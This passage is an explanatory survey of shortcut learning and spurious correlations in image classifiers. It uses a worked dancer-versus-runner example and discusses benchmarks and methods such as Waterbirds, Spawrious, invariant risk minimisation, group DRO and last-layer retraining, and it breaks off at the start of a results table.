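Arm position is probably a better cue than the stage for telling dancers from runners. Suppose the town holds a festival where the race passes the stage and half of the dancers perform in the street, so that half of each group appears with a stage in the picture. As before, 90% of the dancers and 10% of the runners have their arms up. A rule based only on the arms is right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a rule based only on the stage. The ideal classifier from the original collection is also right only 50% of the time, because it follows the stage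 whenever the two cues disagree.

The position of the arms could also become unreliable, for example if the runners were photographed at the finishing line, where they may raise their arms as dancers do. But it is a more reliable cue than the stage, because it stays with the dancer when she performs somewhere else. A network is most likely to learn to use it if the photographs contain few other differences between dancers and runners, for instance if they all pose in the same empty studio.

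## How a change of setting exposes what was learned

A random split leaves stages and dancing correlated in the held-out photographs, so testing on them can't show whether a network relies on the stage. Finding out requires testing the network on photographs in which the two are no longer correlated.

In one version of a popular story, the US Army trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network classified another 100 photographs correctly, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

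The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many contradictory versions of it, whose sources mostly cite one another. In some, the network tells American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones, and the cue may be the time of day or the way a laboratory developed the film. The essay suggests the story grew out of a question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about some early neural network research, whose data had been designed to avoid such misleading cues. It accepts that networks do learn them, but recommends using documented examples instead of the tank story.

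### What can change between two collections

Two collections of photographs can differ in several ways. Write $y$ for the label, $x$ for the image, $P_{\text{old}}$ for probabilities in the training collection and $P_{\text{new}}$ for probabilities in the new one. In the athletics club's archive, where only 10% of the photographs showed dancers, the proportions of the labels had changed:

$$P_{\text{old}}(y) \neq P_{\text{new}}(y).$$

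In a mechanism shift, as Barsbey and colleagues define it, photographs with a given label look different from before, so $P_{\text{old}}(x \mid y) \neq P_{\text{new}}(x \mid y)$. Spurious correlations fail in a special case of this. The image divides into core features $x^c$ and spurious features $x^s$, and only the spurious ones change their relation to the label:

$$P_{\text{old}}(x^c \mid y) = P_{\text{new}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad P_{\text{old}}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{\text{new}}(x^s \mid y).$$

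Researchers often describe the same situation in terms of groups. A group is a combination of a label $y$ and a spurious feature $a$, such as "dancer without a stage". In a shift of group proportions, some groups become more common and others rarer, while the photographs within each group look the same as before:

$$P_{\text{old}}(y,a) \neq P_{\text{new}}(y,a), \qquad P_{\text{old}}(x \mid y,a) = P_{\text{new}}(x \mid y,a).$$

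Since $P(y,a) = P(y)\,P(a \mid y)$, this can happen because dancers become rarer or because fewer of them appear on a stage. The second is also a mechanism shift, since the stage is part of the picture, so the two definitions overlap.

If the condition on the right holds, and no group was empty in the old collection, the network has already trained on a few examples of every kind of image it will be given. The condition fails if runners start to raise their arms, because runners without a stage then look different from those in the training set, and no change in the proportions of the four groups would describe that difference.

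A change in a feature that never separated the classes can also cause trouble. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) describes a network trained only on people with black hair, which became less confident when classifying people with grey hair. In another case, hair colour correlated with the label, gender, in training. When the researchers reversed that correlation in the test, the network's predictions reversed too.

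### The trained rule at a street festival

Suppose a network has learned the best probabilities for the original 2,000 photographs of dancers and runners, and its training has stopped. The town then holds a festival in the street, which provides 1,000 new photographs of each class. A stage is visible in only 5% of the photographs of each class. The race finishes in the same street, and 70% of the runners raise their arms as they cross the line. Dancers have their arms up in 90% of their photographs, as before.

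| Cues in the photograph | Dancers | Runners | Network's probability of "dancer" | True share of dancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms raised, stage | 45 | 35 | 0.994 | 0.56 |
| Arms lowered, stage | 5 | 15 | 0.679 | 0.25 |
| Arms raised, no stage | 855 | 665 | 0.321 | 0.56 |
| Arms lowered, no stage | 95 | 285 | 0.006 | 0.25 |

The network classifies everyone who is not on a stage as a runner. It classifies 950 of the runners and 50 of the dancers correctly, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. For a person on the road with raised arms, it gives a 32% chance of "dancer", although 56% of these people are dancers.

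The accuracy of a rule based only on the arms falls from 90% to 60%. The rule still identifies 900 dancers, but it now misclassifies 700 runners. No rule that uses only these two cues could do better than 60% at the festival, because the arms have become less informative and the stage has become useless. So only 10 points of the network's 45-point fall come from using the wrong rule. Even a classifier trained at the festival would have lost the other 35 points, because the problem is harder there.

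The network is also far too confident. Its average loss rises from 0.119 to 0.96 nats, which is worse than the 0.693 it would get by assigning a probability of 0.5 every time. On average it gives its chosen label a probability of 75%, so someone relying on its confidence would expect it to be right three quarters of the time.

Suppose instead that the dancers perform mostly in the street while the runners collect their medals on a stage, so that stages appear with 10% of the dancers and 90% of the runners. The network's accuracy is then 10%, which is much better evidence of a shortcut than the 50% at the festival. If the network failed only because the pictures were unfamiliar, it would still be right about half the time. To be wrong nine times out of ten, it must be using a feature whose relation to the label has reversed.

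### Accuracy in the worst group

Testing for a shortcut doesn't always require new photographs. The held-out photographs already include a few dancers without a stage, and the average simply gives them little weight. Let $A_g$ be the classifier's accuracy on group $g$. Then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g P(g)\,A_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g A_g.$$

*The Clever Hans Mirage* gives the same pair of definitions in terms of the loss, with a maximum in place of the minimum.

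In the original collection, the rule based on the stage has an average accuracy of 95% but a worst-group accuracy of 0%, because it misclassifies every dancer without a stage. The arms-only rule scores 90% on both measures, since dancers raise their arms equally often with and without a stage. The arms-only rule is therefore worse on average accuracy but better on worst-group accuracy.

However, someone has to decide which feature defines the groups and record it for every test photograph. If the groups depend on the arms instead of the stage, the stage rule scores 95% in every group, and the arms-only rule scores 0% on dancers with lowered arms. A shortcut that nobody has thought of doesn't show up. The smallest groups also give noisy results. Only 50 of the 2,000 photographs show dancers without a stage, and a network that gets 70% of such pictures right could easily score from 57% to 83%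 on a sample of 50.

Waterbirds, the collection of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, is one of the most widely used tests of this kind. Most of the water birds in the training set appear on water, and networks trained in the standard way do poorly on water birds on land. The best-known method for improving worst-group accuracy, described in the next section, had already reached 90.5% when Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) argued in *Spawrious* that researchers needed harder tests. They point out that just balancing the classes removes most of the difficulty in Waterbirds. All four combinations of bird and background also appear in training, so Waterbirds tests how networks handle a change in the proportions of groups, not a setting they have never seen.

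### Changed backgrounds and new sites

Lynch and colleagues built a test called Spawrious from 152,064 artificial photographs. They used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make pictures of four breeds of dog against six backgrounds, and a captioning program to discard pictures in which no dog was visible. Generating the images gave them complete control over which breed appeared against which background.

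In the simpler arrangement, each breed has its own background. In one version, 97% of the bulldogs in one training environment and 87% in another are in a jungle, and the rest are on a beach, a background all four breeds share. In the test, the breeds swap backgrounds, so all the bulldogs are on mountains, where most of the dachshunds were in training. In the other arrangement, two breeds share two backgrounds. Bulldogs and dachshunds might appear on beaches and in snow, while labradors and corgis appear on mountains and in deserts, and the test swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. A classifier that learned to use the background to narrow the answer to two breeds would therefore pick the wrong two in the test.

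With standard training, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet scored between 65.7% and 72.2% on three versions of the simpler arrangement, and between 47.0% and 72.5% on three versions of the other. None of the six training methods compared scored above 70% on the hardest version, even with a ResNet-50.

A network that used only the background would score 0% on five of the six versions, because their test images show each breed on backgrounds that belonged to other breeds during training. The sixth, a version of the simpler arrangement, tests corgis on snow, which no breed had in its training images. Guessing would score 25%. So these networks had learned quite a lot about dogs and were combining it with the background, much as the best classifier for the original dancer photographs combines the arms with the stage. Standard training would probably score better on an arbitrary arrangement, because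 Lynch and colleagues used a standard classifier's results to choose which combinations of breed and background to include.

Differences between hospitals create changes of setting that nobody designed. Camelyon17 is a collection of small images of breast cancer tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to say whether an image contains any tumour. The test images come from a hospital that is not in the training set. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan the tissue.

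In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many networks on this collection. Networks with about 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals had accuracies ranging from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained when the researchers averaged each kind of network's accuracy over ten training runs. Heavily altering the training images, called data augmentation, reduced the variation but did not remove it.

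Camelyon17 has the advantage of using a real change of setting, but this makes a low score harder to interpret. In Spawrious, little besides the background could cause a drop in score. In Camelyon17's tissue images, a network may have learned that one hospital's stain goes with tumours, or it may just fail to recognise cells in an unfamiliar shade of purple.

### Pneumonia, chest tubes and beer

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) went further towards separating these explanations in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and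 1 for a perfect ranking.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, partly because many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave their beds for an X-ray, and partly because the labelling program for Mount Sinai applied the pneumonia label more liberally. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

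Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right about more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Most regions of the picture were enough to identify the source, so the network did not need the metal token in the corner. Technicians place this token to mark the patient's left or right side, and it differs between hospitals.

The network's AUC of 0.931 came largely from recognising the hospital. When the researchers tested the same network on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The shortcut can't help within a single hospital, because every patient comes from the same place. So despite the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, the network detected pneumonia about as well in Indiana as it had at Mount Sinai.

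Zech and colleagues also deliberately varied the strength of the shortcut. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, changing only how the cases were divided between the sources.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC on familiar hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

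As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the network's score improved at the hospitals it was trained on and got worse in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network was using the hospital to make its predictions, because nothing else about the sampling had changed. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of the patients there had pneumonia. On the original data, performance dropped significantly at a new hospital in only three of five comparisons, and networks trained on just one of the two sources did about as well in Indiana as on their own source.

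Testing a classifier at a new hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. *RoentMod*, which presents a system that edits chest X-rays to find shortcuts, lists medical devices among their well-established causes. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network that was supposed to detect collapsed lungs but instead detected chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with tubes, so this network might well pass a test at a new hospital. It would fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Finding the problem requires testing the network on images of collapsed lungs without tubes, a group in the sense defined above.

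A shortcut can also be detected without a change of setting, when a network predicts something that its images should not reveal. For *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays from a large arthritis study to predict whether the patients avoided beer or refried beans. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, the predictions were surprisingly accurate despite having no medical basis. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 article on the language people use about AI, calls the accuracy for refried beans moderate.

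The networks used cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinic where the X-ray was taken. These cues would be useful if the clinics' patients differ in what they eat and drink. Trying to remove the cues helped little, because the networks switched to others they had not used before. The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. If they had predicted a disease with the same accuracy, readers would probably have taken the result for a medical discovery.

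Covering parts of an image can also reveal shortcuts, but it sometimes misses them. *Mask of Truth* (2025) found strong evidence of shortcuts by covering parts of chest X-rays, but the networks' scores gave no sign of one in the eye photographs doctors use to detect glaucoma. The researchers warn that a network can focus on the right region and still use the wrong feature within it.

### When familiar accuracy predicts new accuracy

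These cases suggest that accuracy on familiar data says little about accuracy elsewhere. Miller and colleagues found that it often says a great deal. They trained more than 3,000 classifiers, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on held-out data and on data from a changed setting. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points usually lay close to a line,

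$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that an improvement from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%.

| Training data | Changed setting | Share of variation explained by the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new collection made in the same way | 99.7% |
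| ImageNet | A new collection made in the same way | 99.6% |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 98.4% |
| Wildlife cameras | New camera locations | 88.1% for networks that first trained on ImageNet, 53.6% for others |

Changing the size of the network, the length of training or the amount of data moved a classifier along the line relating accuracy in the original setting to accuracy in the new one, but rarely off it. The Camelyon17 dataset was one of the few exceptions.

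The line usually lies below where the two accuracies would be equal, so almost all classifiers do worse in the new setting. Accuracy fell substantially even on new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet made by closely following the original procedure. A drop by itself is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the new pictures may be harder, as they were at the festival, where the best possible accuracy with two cues fell to 60%.

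The dancer example shows how the line can coexist with a shortcut. The line's regularity seems to count against shortcuts being common and harmful, because one might expect some classifiers to gain accuracy on familiar data by using them and then lose it in the new setting. But suppose a neighbouring town has stages behind 92% of its dancers and 8% of its runners, and raised arms in 85% of the dancer photographs and 15% of the others. The stage rule's accuracy falls from 95% to 92%, and the arms-only rule's falls from 90% to 85%. The stage rule is still the more accurate of the two, although it uses only the stage.

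In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a change of setting reveals that a model relies on spurious features. They show that under these conditions, models' accuracy in the original setting is no longer strongly correlated with their accuracy in the new one (the "line" in the title). They found that most leading benchmarks still show this correlation. In their view, these benchmarks don't include the kind of change that makes spurious features harmful, so good results on them are no evidence that a model avoids shortcuts. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

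This argument risks being circular. If researchers discard every test that produces a line, the remaining tests will make shortcuts look harmful by construction. The argument still shows that the line can't settle whether networks use shortcuts. It doesn't show how often the places where people use these networks resemble the neighbouring town rather than the festival, though Miller's results suggest that places like the neighbouring town are fairly common.

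Another reply is that the line is partly a product of averaging. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 networks for each of several collections and recorded which networks classified each new image correctly. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for a large set of new images on which networks that did better on familiar data did worse. Here are some of the largest sets with a clearly negative correlation.

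| Collection | Share of the new images in the set |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | About three quarters |
| Camelyon17, two different hospitals | About 25% and 40% |
| Wildlife cameras at a new location | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy in the familiar setting and accuracy in the new one was 0.86 when measured on all the new images and −0.60 on only the selected ones. The wildlife camera images that were not selected tended to resemble the training data, with a bobcat in the middle of the picture in daylight, while the selected ones showed animals partly hidden or photographed in infrared.

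The researchers chose the images with one set of networks and measured the correlation with another, to guard against the objection that anyone who searches through tens of thousands of images for a negative correlation will find one. For chest X-rays, the correlation stayed negative even when the two sets contained different families of network, although its strength changed. Randomly selected images still had the positive correlation, and the images that networks most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. The procedure also doesn't produce a large set of images everywhere, as the small share for the sketches shows.

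Spurious features may not explain all of these sets. Suppose the new hospital labels borderline X-rays as healthy, while the old ones labelled them as diseased. The networks that had best learned the old standard would then make the most mistakes on those X-rays, even if they used no shortcut. Comparing the selected images with the most difficult ones helps to rule out random labelling errors, but not a systematic difference in labelling. This is a real possibility, because Zech's hospitals differed in how readily they labelled X-rays as pneumonia.

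Wrong labels in the training data can also change how accuracy on familiar data relates to accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) coloured handwritten digits so that colour correlated with the label, trained networks until they fitted every example, and tested them on digits for which the correlation was weaker. Accuracy on familiar and new digits rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, accuracy on new digits fell as accuracy on familiar ones rose. More than 400 networks trained on satellite images, in which the label correlated with the part of the world, showed the same pattern. The two accuracies still rose together when the labels were correct, or when training stopped before the networks had fitted all the wrong ones.

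The likely reason is that a network can only fit a wrongly labelled picture by using some irrelevant detail, since the core features point to the other label. Relying on these details does little harm on familiar data, but they change in a new setting. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove that the error in the new setting grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses and the weight it gives them. In simulations, more training data made this worse, because a larger collection contains more wrong labels to fit.

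This result partly supports Miller. A spurious correlation alone did not reverse the trend in these experiments, perhaps because networks trained on the same data rely on the shortcut to a similar degree and differ mainly in how well they use other features. The dancer example compares a rule that uses only the stage with one that uses only the arms, but ordinary training would rarely produce two networks that different.

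Worst-group accuracy on familiar data is also an unreliable guide to performance in a new setting. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tested models trained on data pooled from several sources, and varied how strongly the source correlated with the label. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy on the familiar mixture did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy on new mixtures.

Some methods are meant to predict accuracy in a new setting without new labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they failed when the groups differed by a strong spurious correlation but worked reasonably well on groups without one. The festival example suggests why a method based on confidence would fail, since the network's probabilities implied an accuracy of 75% when the true figure was 50%. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, the size of the shift, meaning how far the relation between source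 and label had moved, did predict worst-group accuracy. For the dancers, measuring the shift would mean counting the stages at the festival before trusting the network there.

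## What information beyond labels can separate core from spurious features

Counting the stages at the festival would give people a reason not to trust the network there, but improving the network requires using the extra information in training. In the two-stream action network, for example, software had marked which pixels belonged to the person, and the body stream learned to use them.

Methods that add information beyond the labels also test the explanation of why ordinary training fails. If the same kind of network learns to use a core feature when given the same photographs and one more piece of information, then the photographs contained the feature and the network could represent it. In that case, ordinary training failed because nothing in the labels favoured that feature over the others.

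### Photographs from several places

Suppose half of the dancer and runner photographs come from one town and half from another. A rule based on the arms is right 90% of the time in both towns, while a rule based on the stage is right 95% of the time in the first town and 85% in the second. Both rules are right 90% of the time on the combined photographs, so overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer the arms. A record of which town each photograph came from does give a reason, because it shows that only the arms rule is equally accurate in both towns.

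Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers routinely discard such records. The handwritten digits in the popular MNIST collection came from different writers, for example, and its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would be alike. Invariant risk minimisation, the method they proposed in 2019, keeps the environments apart. An environment is a set of examples collected under one set of circumstances, such as one town. The method divides the network into a part $\Phi$ that turns an image into features and a final classifier $w$ that turns the features into a prediction, and solves

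$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{such that}\quad R^e(w\circ\Phi)\le R^e(v\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every classifier } v \text{ and every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The condition means that a single classifier has to be the best possible one for those features in every environment. The stage fails this condition, because a stage is worth log odds of 2.94 in the first town and 1.73 in the second. The arms meet it, with 2.20 in both.

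Each condition contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes the exact version very hard to solve for a neural network. The practical version replaces the conditions with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network, $w$ is a number that multiplies its output, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient measures whether making the outputs more or less extreme would lower the loss in that environment. A network that used only the stage would learn log odds of 2.20 from the shuffled photographs. The loss would be lowest if these were multiplied by 1.34 in the first town and 0.79 in the second, so the network would incur a penalty in both.

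Arjovsky's team tested the method on coloured digits. The task was to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

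| Training | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The last row shows that ordinary training learns the shapes well when there is no colour to use. When colour was present, a record of which environment each digit came from was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy. This is consistent with ordinary training failing here because it lacks information, rather than because the shapes are too hard to learn.

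Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the comparison was not quite fair, because the invariant method's settings, such as $\lambda$, were chosen partly by accuracy in the test environment, while the settings for ordinary training were arbitrary. When they drew the settings at random for both, the invariant method still had a clearly lower test loss on the original problem. But choosing among those networks by their performance in the training environments would have selected one that did worse than making no prediction.

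The method must also assume that the core feature's relation to the label is the same in every environment and that the spurious feature's relation varies. Two random halves of one dataset don't count as two environments, because every correlation is equally strong in both.

This assumption can rule out a good feature. Raised arms are a weaker sign of dancing in the athletics club's archive than in the original collection, because dancers are rarer there. The method, if trained on both collections, would penalise using the arms, even though dancers and runners move the same way in both. A method that compared the features separately for each label would keep the arms as a feature. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, such methods could in principle also solve the coloured digits problem, but they would fail if the mix of digits changed between environments.

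### Proofs of failure and a large comparison

To find out which cue the practical version relies on, Kamath and colleagues reduced the coloured digits to two yes-or-no cues, shape and colour. With the original cue strengths, it ignored colour, as intended. But when they made shape right 90% of the time, and colour right 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other, it relied on colour more than ordinary training did. When colour was right only 10% of the time, the practical version's squared-error loss was 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the exact version.

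The penalty does not detect this because it only checks whether rescaling all the outputs together would help. The solution it accepts is slightly overconfident when shape and colour agree and too cautious when they disagree. These errors cancel in both environments, so no rescaling helps. Adding more environments does not rule out this solution, as long as colour predicts the label correctly more than 72% of the time in each.

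In this example, all the predictors give the same yes-or-no answers because shape is the stronger cue, and they differ only in confidence. Real networks trained on coloured digits with these cue strengths failed less badly than expected from the mathematics, and the invariant method did about as well as ordinary training.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a more general limit. It assumes that, given the label, the core features follow the same distribution in every environment while the spurious ones shift. If the image is a linear mixture of the two, the exact method finds the right predictor when there are more environments than dimensions of spurious variation. Otherwise, it relies on spurious features. If the stage, the floor, the lighting, the clothes and the crowd each varied along one dimension, the dancer photographs would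 have to come from at least six towns, and real photographs surely vary in many more ways.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that, when core and spurious features are mixed nonlinearly, some predictor almost satisfies the penalised objective and looks nearly perfect in the training environments, yet behaves like an ordinarily trained one in any environment that is different enough. If the spurious correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent would find this predictor, and the experiment with coloured digits is some evidence that gradient descent need not.

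Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed invariant risk minimisation, then tested it against its rivals. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they built DomainBed, a test suite of seven image collections, each divided into several environments. They hid one environment at a time and trained on the rest with nine methods. For each method, they tried 20 random combinations of settings and chose among them in three ways. They repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

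| How they chose the settings | Coloured digits, ordinary | Coloured digits, invariant | All seven collections, ordinary | All seven collections, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leaving out one training environment at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Images from the hidden environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

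Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point, whichever way they chose the settings. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, probably because their version used a larger network, heavily altered training images and carefully tuned settings.

On the coloured digits, the invariant method has a large advantage only in the last row, which requires labelled images from the environment the network is supposed to be unprepared for. This is probably because colour helps in most of the training environments, so choosing the settings that do best there tends to select a network that uses colour, even though the penalty discourages it.

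DomainBed is weaker evidence about whether knowing the environment helps in general. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in all its datasets except the coloured digits, changing the environment alters how the images look but probably not how they relate to the labels. Salaudeen's team later made a similar criticism of most benchmarks of this kind. If no correlation reverses between environments, a model trained in the ordinary way can use all of them with little harm.

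### Known groups

Someone who already suspects the stage can give the network more specific information by recording, for every training photograph, whether it shows one. This divides the photographs into four groups by label and stage. Group distributionally robust optimisation, usually shortened to group DRO, then minimises the loss in whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}-\ln p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),$$

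where $n_g$ is the number of photographs in group $g$. In practice, training keeps increasing the weight of the groups with the highest loss.

In the original collection, this objective makes the 50 dancers without a stage count as much as the 950 with one. With all four groups weighted equally, the stage no longer predicts the label, and the best network given only the two cues uses the arms alone. The earlier comparison of the two rules showed that this lowers average accuracy slightly but greatly improves accuracy on the worst group. It also raises the average loss, so ordinary training would not have produced this network.

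Minimising the worst loss helps much less when it is taken over towns instead of groups. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimising the worst loss over environments amounts to minimising some weighted average of their losses. The stage predicts the label at least 85% of the time under any weighting of the two towns, so the network can still lower its loss by using it.

Group DRO requires somebody to know the spurious feature, record it for the whole training set, and have at least a few examples of every group. Like worst-group accuracy, it does not test whether that person chose the right feature.

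### Retraining only the last layer

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) measured a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 68.8% for ordinary training and 90.6% for group DRO. They wanted to know whether group DRO had taught the network better features or only better ways of combining the ones it had.

The last layer of a network computes a weighted sum of the features from the layers before it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed replacing this layer after ordinary training and leaving the earlier layers unchanged. They fitted the new layer on a small set of held-out images in which all groups were equally common. This amounts to logistic regression and takes very little computing.

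Retraining the last layer raised the worst-group accuracy of the ordinarily trained Waterbirds network from 68.8% to 91.1%. The group DRO network had 90% after the same retraining. Across six image and text datasets, Izmailov and colleagues found that no specialised method was more than one or two points better than ordinary training once they had retrained the last layer. Most of group DRO's advantage must therefore have come from the weights in the last layer.

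Kirichenko and colleagues also examined what networks had learned from ordinary training. They made several versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, trained a network on each, and tested it on pictures with backgrounds and on birds against plain grey.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
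| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was never trained on birds against the wrong background, and it usually misclassified them. But when the background was removed, it classified birds almost as well as a network trained only on birds without backgrounds, so it had learned the core feature and gave it too little weight. The network in the bottom row could not have learned the correlation, yet its worst-group accuracy was still only 75.2%. Unfamiliar backgrounds seem to cause errors even without a shortcut, so low worst-group accuracy may not mean that a network relies on one.

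Like the networks in the block-by-block experiment, these had trained on ImageNet first, but two further results suggest that this does not fully explain why they recognised the birds. Izmailov and colleagues also used satellite images and chest X-rays that had the chest-tube problem described earlier. Both look nothing like ImageNet's images, but ordinary training still did about as well as the specialised methods once the networks had a new last layer.

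The other result comes from the images Shah's team had used, which stack a simple digit above a more complicated picture. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on these without ImageNet. When the digit always matched the label, the networks again relied on it completely. A new last layer still recovered the lower picture with high accuracy when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck, the case Shah's team had tested. If the digit was wrong in as few as 1% of the training images, however, a new last layer could recover even the cars and trucks nearly as well as a network trained on them alone.

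The claim that networks fail to capture what makes someone a dancer is therefore too strong. In many cases, ordinary training produces features that describe the body, but the stage features outweigh them in the last layer, as in the linear example with a stage score and a body score. The action network that did no better than chance on bodies alone may also have contained more information about them than its answers showed.

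This explanation has limits. In the hardest case, where the shortcut was perfect and the core feature was much harder to learn, much of the information wasn't there to recover. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can also discard important attributes before the last layer. They trained a new classifier on features selected from all the layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

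Retraining the last layer also requires knowing which group each image belongs to, but only for a small set of images. Those images should be new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues got considerably worse results when they reused the training images, perhaps because the network had already memorised the exceptions to the spurious correlation and no longer made errors on them.

### Modelling the whole photograph

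Group DRO and last-layer retraining only work against a shortcut that somebody has noticed. A generative classifier needs no list of suspects, because it gets its extra information from the photograph itself. Instead of learning the probability of the label directly, it learns $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of the whole image given the label, and then uses Bayes' rule to choose the label with the largest value of

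$$p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

For images, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* uses diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. During training, the network receives a photograph with random noise added, along with its label, and learns to predict the noise. To classify a new photograph, the program adds noise to it and has the network predict that noise twice, once with the label "dancer" and once with "runner". It repeats this with 100 different noise samples and picks the label with the smaller average error.

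In theory, using a generative classifier should make no difference to the two-cue example. A photograph of a dancer shows raised arms and no stage with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and a photograph of a runner does with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. Bayes' rule then gives a 32% chance of "dancer", as before. A perfect generative classifier and a perfect ordinary one agree on every photograph, so any advantage must come from what imperfect networks learn during training.

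A generative network can't eliminate its error by learning the stage alone, because it also has to model the pixels of the arms and legs. The paper tested this on online comments labelled as toxic or not, using a text model that predicts a comment word by word. The gradient from the majority of examples soon vanished in the ordinary classifier, but it stayed roughly constant in the generative one, growing slightly.

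Training an ordinary classifier to model the text as an extra task didn't help. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% without the extra task and 35.4% with it, compared with 61.4% when the model had to predict the text from the label. Larger ordinary networks didn't close the gap either.

The main results cover five datasets. The changed-setting columns show accuracy on the worst group, except for the tissue dataset, where they show accuracy on images from a new hospital.

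| Collection | Ordinary, familiar setting | Generative, familiar setting | Ordinary, changed setting | Generative, changed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
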